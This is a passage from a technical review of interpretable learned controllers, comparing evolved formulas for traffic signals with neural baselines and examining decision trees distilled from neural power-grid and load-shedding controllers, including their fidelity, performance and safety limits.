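The formulas transferred to other cities far better than the neural controllers did. MPLight, trained at one junction in Hangzhou, took 1,241 seconds in Jinan, where max-pressure took 340 without any training. Beating a network that performs this badly is weak evidence of good control, so max-pressure is the more useful comparison. π-Light's programs beat max-pressure by 8 to 34 percent in all six of Gu and colleagues' transfers. Xie and colleagues report that their extracted formulas cut travel time in new cities by an average of 33 to 54 percent, but this is relative to the transferred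 teachers, and they acknowledge that the figures do not show how good the control is in absolute terms. The GPLight+ paper tests transfer more narrowly, between three traffic records on the same roads in Jinan.

The least disputed advantage of formulas is that they can run on simple hardware. The ATmega328P, a cheap microcontroller, has 2 kilobytes of working memory and runs at 8 million cycles per second. If each calculation takes 400 cycles, as Liao and colleagues assume, MPLight's network would need about nine seconds per decision, and its parameters would take up more than twice the chip's working memory. A formula with 62 calculations would need about three milliseconds. But the controller still has to count waiting and approaching vehicles on every lane, including lanes that lead away from the junction. If cameras do the counting, the image processing will need much more computing power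 than either the formula or the network.

### One program and one decision

The best program that Gu and colleagues found for Hangzhou2 has four lines, which amount to this formula:

$$v = W_{\text{in}} + N_{150} - \begin{cases} C_{\text{out}} & \text{if } C_{\text{out}} > 12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ is the number of vehicles waiting on the incoming lane, $N_{150}$ is the number of vehicles on that lane within 150 metres of the junction, and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the number of vehicles on the outgoing lane. A waiting car within 150 metres counts twice because it is included in both $W_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{150}$, while a moving car within that distance counts once. The outgoing lane has no effect until it holds more than 12 vehicles, and then all of them count against the movement.

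Suppose a junction has one phase for north–south traffic and one for east–west traffic, with these invented counts:

| Movement | Waiting | Within 150 m | On outgoing lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Southbound | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Eastbound | 9 | 12 | 14 | 9 + 12 − 14 = 7 |
| Westbound | 5 | 7 | 10 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

The north–south phase scores 23 and the east–west phase scores 19, so north–south gets the green light even though more cars are waiting to go east and west. If one car leaves the eastbound outgoing lane, the east–west score rises to 20. If a second car leaves, the lane is down to 12 vehicles, the penalty no longer applies, and the east–west score rises to 33, so the lights change.

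An engineer can see from this that the threshold of 12 matters much more than any single car, and that a detector that miscounts by one could change the decision. She can also correct this, for instance by subtracting only the vehicles above 12. Finding such a jump in a neural network would require testing it on a great many combinations of counts.

### What the terms mean

The Hangzhou2 program is a variant of max-pressure. Both rules raise a phase's score for vehicles on the incoming lane and lower it for vehicles on the outgoing lane, but max-pressure subtracts every vehicle ahead, even when the road has plenty of room. If no car is more than 150 metres away, max-pressure scores the phases in the example at 2 and −5. After the two cars leave, the scores are 2 and −3, so the north–south phase stays green. The threshold makes physical sense because cars can still enter a moderately full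 road.

But the search probably did not learn the threshold for that reason. Hangzhou2 has only one junction, so no red light further along could hold up the traffic leaving it. In that simulation, more than 12 vehicles on an outgoing lane probably meant that a large group had just passed through. The term may therefore have helped by moving the green on to another phase, whereas in a real street grid it would keep cars out of a congested road. An engineer can read the program to see what it calculates, but also needs to know the training conditions to judge why a term is there.

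The program found for Manhattan is just as short and has a clear fault. It counts all vehicles within 200 metres on an incoming lane, unless the lane has more than 10 vehicles, in which case it counts only those that are waiting. If the outgoing lane is empty, an incoming lane with 10 vehicles, three of them waiting, scores 10, but the score falls to 3 when an eleventh vehicle approaches. The program is easy to read but would fail the test of Ault and colleagues, which requires that raising an input never reverse its effect. The fault may rarely matter in the simulation, where a lane with more than 10 vehicles probably has a long queue, but it could matter on a fast road with heavy, moving traffic.

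The extracted formulas also resemble known rules. For one traffic record at a third Hangzhou junction, MPLight's student scores a phase as

$$P_{\text{sum}} + P_{\text{max}} + 0.15\,I + \beta .$$

$P_{\text{sum}}$ is the total pressure of the phase, as in max-pressure, and $P_{\text{max}}$ is the pressure of its most congested direction, both normalised. $I$ is 1 if the phase is already green and 0 if not, so the third term discourages switching, which wastes time on yellow lights. The constant $\beta$ is 0.42 for two of the four phases, 0.24 for another and −0.34 for the last.

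Average travel time was 84.0 seconds with this formula, compared with 86.0 with the neural teacher and 104.0 with max-pressure. The formula chose the same phase as the teacher 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for max-pressure. An engineer could learn from this that a traditional rule with a few adjustments captures nearly everything the network does at this junction. The constants are harder to justify, because the optimiser chose them only to improve agreement with the teacher. They differ by up to 0.76, five times the bonus for staying green. This may reflect a turning movement that usually has little traffic, but the formula doesn't show the reason.

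Another formula, extracted from a teacher called CoLight, shows how a fault can pass the automatic checks. The formula scores a phase by its number of vehicles $V$, and adds $0.2V^2$ if the phase is already green. If $V$ is a plain count and the phase constants are equal, ten vehicles on the green phase score 10 + 20 = 30. A side road with 25 waiting cars scores only 25, so it gets no green as long as new arrivals keep the main road at ten. The formula satisfies the traffic logic in the checks because more demand always raises a phase's score and being green never lowers it. A traffic engineer would probably notice the problem on a first reading and set a maximum green time.

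Squares and products make a short formula's behavior harder to predict. In SymLight's formula $LI \times DI^2$, which the search found for Hangzhou1, $LI$ measures how full the incoming lane is. $DI$ is the number of vehicles close enough to get through in one green, divided by all vehicles at the junction. If the lanes have equal capacity and every car is close to the junction, a lane's score is proportional to the cube of its number of cars. A phase with 6 cars in each of two lanes scores 216 + 216 = 432, and one with 8 cars in a single lane scores 512, so the formula gives green to the 8 cars before the 12. Perhaps this prevents any single queue from becoming very long, but the search kept the formula only for its travel time.

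### From one junction to a network

A formula that explains each decision at a junction may explain very little about congestion across a city. The clearest case is a formula that GPLight+ found for a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou:

$$0.9 \times \text{waiting vehicles} + 0.1 \times \text{all vehicles on the incoming lane}.$$

Since "all vehicles" includes those waiting, each waiting car has a weight of 1 and each moving car 0.1. The rule leaves out the road ahead. Liao and colleagues suggest that the rule is probably enough in small networks with light traffic, where queues rarely reach back from one junction to the next.

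The formula can waste green time when the road ahead is full. Suppose 15 cars are waiting to enter a road already full with 20 cars, while 10 cars on the side street have an empty road ahead. The formula scores the two directions 15 and 10 and gives green to the cars that cannot move. At the next decision the scores are the same or worse, so the side street keeps waiting until the next junction lets some traffic through. Max-pressure would score the directions −5 and 10 and give green to the side street. Reading the formula alone would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how long the next road is and what the next signal does.

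Other GPLight+ formulas do include the road ahead, often by subtracting the number of vehicles in its right-turn lane. According to the team, right turns in the simulation never have to wait for a green light, so a queue in that lane means serious congestion further on. The term makes sense under that assumption, but where drivers may not turn right on red, an ordinary red light would also fill the lane and lower the score, even without congestion further on.

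Comparisons between road networks give some indication of how much performance is lost by looking only at nearby lanes. PressLight, the main rival to GPLight+, trains a separate neural policy for each junction. It had shorter travel times than GPLight+ on two of the six traffic records, 316 against 329 seconds in Jinan and 397 against 410 in Hangzhou. In each city, this was the record with the most completed journeys. On Manhattan's 196 junctions, however, GPLight+ had travel times about 5 percent shorter than PressLight's, so heavy traffic does not always favour separate policies.

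In the smaller Manhattan network, travel time was 209 seconds with programs that π-Light had found at a single Hangzhou junction and 204 seconds with programs it had found in Manhattan. Searching on all 48 junctions together thus improved travel time by only about 2 percent. Either this simulated traffic needs little coordination, or the programs cannot express coordination because their language describes only adjacent lanes. Xie and colleagues also tested their formulas with a surge in demand and with the busiest approach closed for a fifth of the episode. On average, the formulas did about 1 percent better than their neural-network teachers, and they matched or beat them in 223 of 420 cases. This suggests that the formulas cope with disruption about as well as their teachers do, but most of the teachers also decide from local measurements.

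### How strong the neural baselines were

The teams conclude that readable policies don't have to perform worse. Gu and colleagues report that π-Light beat every other method on five of six networks, and Liao and colleagues report that SymLight had the shortest travel times on all six. But several of the neural controllers in these comparisons had plainly failed to learn. In Manhattan, travel time was 1,713 seconds with CoLight, which shares information between neighbouring junctions, and 1,062 seconds with fixed-time signals. Another neural method, FRAP, averaged 532 seconds with a standard deviation of 362, so some of its runs were far worse than others.

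Even the results for the best neural baseline, MPLight, varied from one paper to another. On Hangzhou1, it averaged 119.6 seconds (standard deviation 43) in the π-Light paper and 100.8 seconds (standard deviation 3) in tests by Xie and colleagues. Gu and colleagues' result for π-Light was 90.5 seconds, which is 24 percent better than the first figure and 10 percent better than the second. The SymLight paper's results for MPLight are identical to those in the π-Light paper to the last decimal, so they don't count as a second test.

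The searches also had the advantage of ranking candidates by average travel time across the whole network, the measure used in the final comparison. The neural methods mostly learned from local substitutes, such as the queue or pressure at each junction. They also trained for fewer episodes, 128, while π-Light used about 450, SymLight 500 and GPLight+ about 5,100. More episodes did not always mean more computing time, however. One π-Light search in Jinan took 0.47 hours, while training MPLight took 0.92 hours.

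Weak teachers also distort the averages for the extracted formulas. CoLight's students cut travel time by 11.5 percent on average, but they matched or beat their teacher in only 17 of 35 tests. Most of the gain came from Manhattan, where travel time was 1,669 seconds under the teacher and 608 under the student, which is still about three times as long as under a good controller. MPLight was a more consistent teacher, and its students cut travel time by only 0.5 percent on average.

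Changing the search or the inputs eliminated some of the performance losses in that study without a more complex kind of policy. Students of TinyLight, a deliberately small network, were 8.4 percent slower than their teacher. With ten functions and ten generations instead of five of each, they were 1.5 percent faster. Students of EcoLight, which only decides whether to keep the current phase or switch to the next, were 18 percent slower than EcoLight despite agreeing with it 84 percent of the time, the highest fidelity in the main experiment. A wrong switch changes every later choice, so the errors accumulated. These students scored each phase only by the traffic it served, while EcoLight compared traffic on the green and red sides. When the students received both inputs, fidelity rose to 94 percent and they became 2.7 percent faster than EcoLight.

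Imitating a teacher may worsen a controller's performance. When Xie and colleagues selected formulas for fidelity alone, the students were 14 percent slower than their teachers on average. Selecting for travel time alone made them 13 percent faster than their teachers, and selecting for a combination of the two made them 8 percent faster. The team also adapted the three older methods to learn from MPLight's decisions. Under these conditions, PPL-TSC had the lowest average travel time in new cities, 233 seconds compared with 275 to 306 for the others. But on Hangzhou1, travel times were about 98 seconds with the adapted π-Light and 101 with the adapted SymLight, compared with about 90 for the original versions, which search directly for short travel times.

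The most informative neural result is MPLight's in Manhattan, because the network clearly trained well there. Average travel time was 195.6 seconds with MPLight, 5 percent longer with π-Light, 1 percent longer with GPLight+, and slightly shorter with SymLight. Where a formula outperforms a network, it is probably because the network was not trained well enough. A better test of the performance gap would first train a network to copy the formula's decisions, then train it further to reduce average travel time.

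## Decision trees extracted from neural grid controllers

Searching for a formula is harder on a power grid, where a controller may have to score hundreds of switching actions. Some researchers who want a readable grid controller therefore train a neural network and then distil it into a decision tree. The tree can control the grid in place of the network or explain the network's behaviour, and some studies propose using the same tree for both.

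### From a teacher's records to a tree

Distilling a network into a tree takes four steps:

1. The trained network, or teacher, controls the simulated grid while a program records each observation and the action that the network picks.
2. The researchers select the records to learn from, for example only those in which a line is close to its limit.
3. A standard algorithm such as CART fits a tree to these records. It tries every input and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this in each branch until the tree reaches its size limit.
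4. The tree controls the simulated grid itself, in episodes that played no part in training.

Suppose the records contain 100 states, and the teacher switched substation A in 60 of them and substation B in 40. One possible test, whether the loading of a certain line exceeds 0.95, splits the states into two branches of 50. The teacher chose A 48 times in one branch and B 38 times in the other, so a tree with this single test matches the teacher's choice in 86 of the 100 states. Further tests within each branch would increase the number of matches but make the tree larger.

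### How small errors compound

The tree learns only from states that the teacher reached, so once it is in control, one mistake can lead to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate in states from the teacher's own runs, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, and $C(\pi)$ the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. For a teacher $\pi^*$ and a student $\hat\pi$,

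$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

A day on the grid has 288 five-minute steps. If the student errs in 0.1 percent of the states the teacher visits, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 288 × 0.001, or about 29 percent. After a mistake, the student may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the day, and in the worst case it loses every remaining step, up to 288. Multiplying that loss by the chance of a mistake gives an expected loss of up to 83 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.29 steps.

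A grid can come close to the worst case that the bound describes, because one bad switching action can start a cascade that ends the episode. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained neural networks to imitate two rule-based agents on a 14-substation grid. The networks matched the agents' actions in about 76 percent of test cases and completed 96.3 percent of simulated days, compared with 99.7 and 100 percent for the agents. Some of the failed days came from a single bad action. When a program simulated each proposed action first and blocked those that would overload a line and make matters worse, the completion rate rose to almost 99 percent.

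Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first student learns from the teacher's records as usual. It then runs the system, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The program adds these labels to the records and fits a new student to all of them. After several rounds, the researchers keep the student that does best in validation. A neural teacher can label far more states than a human operator could, because each label takes very little computation.

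With enough rounds, one of the students satisfies

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in states that the students themselves reach, and $u$ is the largest loss, in steps, that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always repair the damage within three steps, $u$ is about 3, and the middle term for the same day is 0.9 steps instead of 83. If a wrong action can black out the grid, no teacher can repair it, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger therefore helps most with recoverable mistakes, such as splitting the wrong substation when the grid is under little stress.

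Plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that its losses need only grow in proportion to episode length under certain conditions. The student must learn by maximising the probability it gives to the teacher's actions, the teacher must follow one fixed rule without randomness, and the student's family of policies must contain the teacher's policy. A small tree rarely meets the last condition, because it cannot reproduce a large neural network exactly. Foster and colleagues also find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the teacher chooses partly at random.

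### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct an example in which a student that rarely disagrees with its teacher earns nothing, while one that disagrees in a large share of states earns almost the maximum. Their method, VIPER, follows DAgger's rounds but gives each state a weight

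$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

which is the teacher's estimate of the return from its own choice minus its estimate for the worst available action. Before fitting each tree, the program redraws the records so that a state appears in proportion to its weight. CART can then run unchanged.

Suppose the return is the number of further steps the grid keeps running. On a calm evening, three actions lead to 2,000, 1,995 and 1,990 steps, so the weight, which is the best return minus the worst, is 10. In a storm, the same actions lead to 2,000, 300 and 0 steps, so the weight is 2,000. The storm state therefore appears 200 times as often in the redrawn records, and the tree's limited number of leaves are used mainly to choose the right action in such states.

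The weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. With hundreds of switching actions, almost every stressed state probably has one that would end the episode quickly, so stressed states may have similar weights even if their plausible mistakes differ greatly in severity. PPO also provides no Q-values, so for such teachers Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of each action's probability. If the teacher gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9 and the least likely one 0.001, the weight is $\ln 900$, or 6.8. This measures how strongly the teacher prefers one action, which reliably indicates how serious a mistake would be only if the teacher is well trained.

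VIPER's trees played a version of Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as DAgger needed. The team wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of their behavior. In a simplified Pong, a verification program searched for starting positions from which the tree would lose. It found one, and the team fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

A tree that software can verify may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, because a person can trace one decision through a deep tree but can't work out its decisions unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*,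 Vos and Verwer (2024) trained a tree limited to 32 leaves for a pole-balancing task and thought even that might be too large to interpret completely, although they could still make sense of its parts.

### A 100-leaf tree for a small grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a distilled tree on a power grid. The test used Grid2Op, the competition simulator, and its 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines, 6 generators, 11 loads and 219 switching actions. The teacher was a PPO network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It was rewarded for survival and spare line capacity and penalised for overloads and illegal actions. During its 200,000 training steps, a program skipped stable periods, when no decision was needed.

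To collect records, they ran the teacher and kept only states in which at least one line had a loading above 0.85. This focuses on important states more simply than VIPER does, without estimating how harmful a mistake would be. For each state they drew three actions at random from the teacher's probabilities, so the same observation could appear with conflicting labels. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest of 100 much larger trees. This was plain imitation without DAgger's further rounds, although a teacher that acts partly at random visits a wider range of states than one that always takes its top choice.

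The finished tree had 100 leaves, 199 nodes and a depth of 18, while the forest had 190,628 nodes. All the controllers then ran the same 100 held-out episodes, each lasting up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks.

| Controller | Agreement with the teacher's top action | Average steps survived | Episodes completed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | – | 1,584 | 3 | 1,821 |
| Neural teacher | – | 3,884 | 37 | 4,530 |
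| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree picked the teacher's top action in fewer than four of every five test states, yet it completed 22 more episodes than the teacher. Its rewards also varied slightly less from episode to episode. The difference in completed episodes is large enough that the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain it. But the comparison includes only one trained teacher, and another PPO run might have produced a better or worse one.

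Dmitruka and Freivalds also present the tree as needing much less computation, but the timings they report hardly show this. Dividing total time by total steps gives about 3.1 milliseconds per step for the network and 3.0 for the tree. Taking no action took 3.8 milliseconds per step, so nearly all the time must have gone into simulating the grid. The tree may well choose an action many times faster, but that would save almost no time in this loop.

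### Why the tree outlasted its teacher

The teacher was only partly trained. By the end of training, the critic accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in returns. The entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, had fallen from 5.35 to 1.40. The maximum entropy for 219 actions is $\ln 219$, or 5.39, and the final value is close to the 1.39 of a policy choosing among four equally likely actions.

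Results from similar tests suggest that a learned agent can do much better on this grid. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing lasted 1,528 steps on average on a 14-substation grid, close to the 1,584 in the tree study. A single learned agent lasted 6,744 steps, longer than a full episode in the tree study. The tests' settings may differ, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that the tree beat a weak teacher. If so, in terms of the gap formula, the tree's lead comes from the network's large training shortfall and is not evidence that trees are better suited to grids.

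A teacher network that spreads its probability over several actions does even worse if it keeps choosing among them at random. Dmitruka and Freivalds attribute part of the tree's advantage to the teacher's random choices, which implies that the network was still sampling its actions during the test. The tree always took the same action in the same situation. Suppose the best action is to keep one substation in a certain layout, and the teacher gives this action a probability of 0.6 at each step. The chance that it will pick the action at all 12 steps of an hour is $0.6^{12}$, or 0.2 percent. Over a week, it will make many unnecessary switches, and some will be harmful.

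The tree's structure also suggests that a simple rule could explain much of its agreement with its teacher. One leaf covers 89.6 percent of the samples, and its action, number 147, reconfigures substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves near the top assign action 67, which reconfigures substation 3. If the test states fall into the leaves in about the same proportions as the samples, all leaves other than the largest can account for at most about 10.4 points of the tree's 78.3 percent agreement. A rule that always chose action 147 would then match the teacher's top action in at least about 68 percent of test states, which is higher than the forest's agreement rate.

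Repeatedly choosing action 147 may have little effect. De Jong and colleagues point out that many switching actions in Grid2Op specify a layout, so repeating one leaves the grid unchanged. If action 147 is one of these, the tree's main policy is to put substation 8 into one good layout and keep it there. The forest's results are consistent with this explanation. It survived 472,804 steps in total, two more than the tree, and completed the same number of episodes, although the two agreed with the teacher at very different rates. Dmitruka and Freivalds take the similar results as evidence that the gain does not depend on one particular tree, but the results would also be similar if both models had chosen the same layout.

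Other studies support the idea that a few robust layouts account for much of controllers' performance. *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) added a search for target layouts to a learned agent. Median survival rose to 1,232 steps, compared with 988 and 806 for two versions without the search. When lines failed unexpectedly in de Jong and colleagues' tests, networks with a rule-based agent as an emergency backup outperformed the rules they had learned from. One of these, the greedy rule, simulates every available action one step ahead. Networks with this rule as backup completed 93.8 percent of days, compared with 81.8 percent for the rule alone. The team suspects that the networks did better because they chose rare actions less often than the rules did. An action that is best in many situations is probably safe in most others too, while a rare one may suit only a narrow set of conditions.

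Three further tests would show how much of the improvement is due to the tree:

- The teacher could run the same 100 episodes while always taking its most probable action. If it completed about 59 of them, removing the randomness would explain the whole gain. This test needs no new training, and the original run of the teacher took only about 20 minutes.
- A fixed rule could apply action 147 whenever a line loading exceeded 0.85. If it did as well as the tree, the other 99 leaves would add nothing.
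- A leading competition agent, or at least the greedy rule, could show whether 59 completed episodes is a good result.

The third comparison is standard practice. Van der Sar and colleagues recommend the greedy rule as a baseline because a learned agent that comes close to it is usually quite good. The rule lasted 7,717 steps in the 2025 comparison, about a thousand more than the single learned agent, and it also beat PPO in Dogoulis and Cordy's tests. Because the greedy rule is also easy to state, a distilled tree that performs worse has little advantage over it except speed.

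A study of a larger grid shows how to separate the causes more carefully. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, trained a neural student on the greedy rule's simulations of a 118-substation grid. Instead of labelling each state with the single best action, they gave every action a share of the label according to the maximum line loading $\rho_a$ it would leave:

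$$\Psi_a = \frac{e^{(1-\rho_a)/0.01}}{\sum_b e^{(1-\rho_b)/0.01}} .$$

If two actions leave loadings of 0.85 and 0.86 and all others are far worse, their shares are about 73 and 27 percent, so the student learns that both are acceptable. The student performed 17 percent better than the greedy rule. The team also trained the same kind of network with single-action labels, and it did worse, so the shared labels explain at least part of the improvement. The student could also check its suggestions in the simulator before acting, which Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree could not. Shared labels would avoid the contradictions in the tree study's records, and Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend testing them.

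### Whether the tree explains the network

The decision tree relies on different inputs from the neural network it was extracted from. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the two using permutation importance, a kind of feature attribution that shuffles the values of one input across the recorded states and measures how much the controller's choices change. The network's most important input was the loading of line 11, and line loadings were its most important group. The most important input for the tree was which busbar element 8 was connected to, and topology inputs dominated. By a second measure, based on how the tree's tests separate the actions, 14 of its 20 most important inputs described the topology and only two were line loadings.

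How the records were selected may have contributed to this. Every recorded state already had a line loaded above 0.85, so the loadings could no longer separate calm states from stressed ones. The topology inputs also reflect the teacher's earlier actions. If the teacher tended to choose action 67 after moving element 8 to the other busbar, the position of element 8 would predict that choice well without being the reason for it. A tree that uses this pattern can imitate the teacher in the teacher's own runs, but when the tree is in control, the position of element 8 depends on the tree's own earlier actions.

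Permutation importance can mislead when inputs are correlated, as they are on a grid, so the rankings are only approximate. But the tree's rankings differ enough from the network's to make the tree a poor explanation of the network. An engineer who asks why the network reconfigured substation 8 would learn from the tree that element 8 was on a particular busbar, while the network was probably responding to a loaded line. The tree also gets the top action wrong in 21.7 percent of test states. Its action was among the teacher's three most probable in 99.9 percent of states, but this is a weak test, because always choosing action 147 would score at least 89 percent, by the same reasoning as before.

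The tree's better performance is evidence against using it as an explanation of the teacher. A perfect copy of the teacher would have completed about 37 episodes. The tree completed 22 more, so it behaves differently over three weeks, however often the two agree in single states. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises earlier extraction methods for pursuing reward at the expense of consistency with the original agent. It adds a measure of fidelity to the training signal, which makes sense if the network will stay in control.

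If the tree replaces the neural controller, its fidelity to that controller no longer matters. Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that the tree's tests suit operators, who think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar. Most decisions are also quick to follow, because 89.6 percent of the samples fall in a single leaf within the top three levels. The rare decisions can take up to 18 tests, and those decisions may include the emergencies in which an operator most needs to understand the tree.

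If the tree replaces the neural network, safety becomes the main concern. In one test episode, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly drove a line to a loading above 1.2. Grid2Op allows such an overload if it ends quickly, so it had little effect on the tree's results. A real operator would regard it as a serious breach, and under the N-1 rule the breach would have begun well before the line reached its limit. The tree's structure suggests how this could happen. The path to its largest leaf tests only topology, so the tree chooses action 147 there whether the most heavily loaded line is at 0.86 or 1.2.

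The overload is a strong reason not to let the tree operate alone, but it counts against the tree as an explanation only if the neural network would have avoided it. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate controller and recommend filters that block dangerous actions, checks against possible line failures and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations. The grid's behaviour would then also depend on these safeguards, so an operator would need to understand them as well as the tree.

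### Slanted splits for load shedding

*Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also distills a neural controller into a tree, using slanted, or oblique, splits. The controller sheds load after a fault, when voltage in part of the grid stays low and may collapse. Shedding too little risks a blackout, while shedding too much cuts off customers unnecessarily.

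An ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold at each branch, such as whether $V_1 < 0.9$, where $V_1$ is the voltage at one point on the grid as a fraction of its normal value. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold:

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + \dots + w_n V_n < c .$$

Suppose the right policy is to shed load when the average of two voltages, $V_1$ and $V_2$, falls below 0.9, and each voltage ranges from 0.8 to 1.0. On a chart with one voltage on each axis, the boundary between shedding and waiting is a diagonal line. A tree needs only one oblique test and two leaves to reproduce it exactly. An ordinary tree can only make horizontal and vertical cuts, so it must approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If it divides the range of $V_1$ into five equal strips and uses a separate threshold for $V_2$ in each, it has 10 leaves and misclassifies 5 percent of cases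 spread evenly over the chart. With 25 strips, it has 50 leaves and misclassifies 1 percent.

Decision boundaries in grid problems often depend on several inputs at once, because voltages and flows act together. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) gives this as a reason to avoid single-input tests when extracting rules about whether a grid is secure, since a shallow tree of such tests fits complex rules poorly.

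Oblique tests are harder to read, however. Wuhan University's *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022), a patent application for the load-shedding method, describes a trial on a standard 39-node grid model. The inputs are measurements from several past moments. If a controller used one voltage per node at ten moments, a single test could contain 390 weights, and a tree with ten tests could contain 3,900. An operator could not work through even one such test in an emergency. Voltages at neighbouring nodes also tend to fall together, so a large weight on one node's voltage does not mean that this node caused the action.

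The 2020 method reduces this problem by making the weights sparse, meaning that most are zero, so each test involves only a few inputs. A test such as $0.7V_4 + 0.3V_8 < 0.9$ is still reasonably easy to read because an engineer can see that a drop at node 4 counts more than twice as much as the same drop at node 8. The number of leaves is therefore a poor measure of an oblique tree's readability, and the number of nonzero weights would be a better one.

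Dai and colleagues choose their splits using the information gain ratio. If $H$ measures how mixed the actions in a group of records are, and a split sends a share $q_k$ of the records to branch $k$, the ratio is

$$\frac{H(\text{parent}) - \sum_k q_k H(\text{branch } k)}{-\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k} .$$

The numerator is the amount of disorder that the split removes, and the denominator measures how evenly the split divides the records. For example, suppose the teacher shed load in 50 of 100 states, and a split puts all 50 of these and 10 others in one branch and the remaining 40 in the other. The disorder falls from 1 to 0.39, a gain of 0.61. The denominator is 0.97, so the ratio is 0.63. The algorithm prefers splits with a higher ratio.

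The teacher in the patent application is a deep Q-network, and the records come from specific fault scenarios. The inventors compare candidate trees by fidelity, control performance and complexity, so that users can choose the balance that suits their application. Dai and colleagues report that their tree outperformed the neural controller, an earlier type of oblique tree and a tree with single-input tests. The tree learned from specific faults, so its results on them are weak evidence of how it would respond to a fault elsewhere on the grid.

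They propose using the tree both to explain the network to dispatchers, who make the final decision, and to replace the network in field devices with little computing power. As with the switching tree, these two uses conflict. A tree that performs better than the network must act differently in some states, and in those states it does not correctly explain the network. Dispatchers would have only seconds to read the tree during a voltage collapse, so they could realistically study it only before an emergency or in a review afterwards.

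Later researchers have tried to improve the extraction. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared three ways of generating records for ordinary and oblique trees, including an iterative one, on classic control problems such as balancing a pole. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains a tree with single-input tests directly by PPO, without a teacher. The tree is the policy from the start, so nothing is lost in converting a network into a tree. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, work on describing exactly which inputs lead a policy network to which outputs, partly motivated by power grids. An exact description would avoid the problem of fidelity, but for a network with many inputs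 it could be far too long to read.

### Little evidence on frequency and dispatch

Very little evidence has been published on readable learned controllers for balancing generation and consumption. The frequency-control agents tested on East China data were neural networks. The switching trees relieve overloaded lines and the load-shedding tree protects voltage, so neither shows how well a readable policy would balance a grid.

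The closest work, *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), distils neural controllers for a building's battery into decision trees. To keep the trees small, it reduces the controllers' actions to charging, idling and discharging and limits the trees to a depth of 5. One resulting rule is to discharge whenever the battery is more than 90 percent full. Otherwise, the decision depends on other operational and economic conditions. The study presents the trees as approximations that cannot replace the neural controllers, and it does not test whether people understand them.

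*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) aims for trees that could run household heat pumps in practice. Its trees can be deeper on one side, which makes better use of a limited number of tests. But a household controller can draw whatever power it needs from the grid, while a balancing controller has to correct the shortages and surpluses that all users cause together.

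Trees with fixed actions are also less suited to balancing than to switching. Switching selects a substation layout from a list, but a generator can produce any amount of power within its range. A tree with eight leaves can output at most eight different amounts. If these are the multiples of 10 from 0 to 70 megawatts and the grid needs 14, the output will be too low or too high, and it may alternate between the two. Putting a short formula in each leaf would solve this but make the tree somewhat harder to read.

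Conventional generators already follow a simple, readable balancing rule. A governor raises a generator's output in proportion to how far the frequency has fallen. With a typical setting, a 500-megawatt generator adds 20 megawatts when the frequency drops from 50 to 49.9 hertz. A readable learned policy would have to improve on this rule as well as match a neural network, and the building studies test neither.

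## Explaining a voltage controller after training

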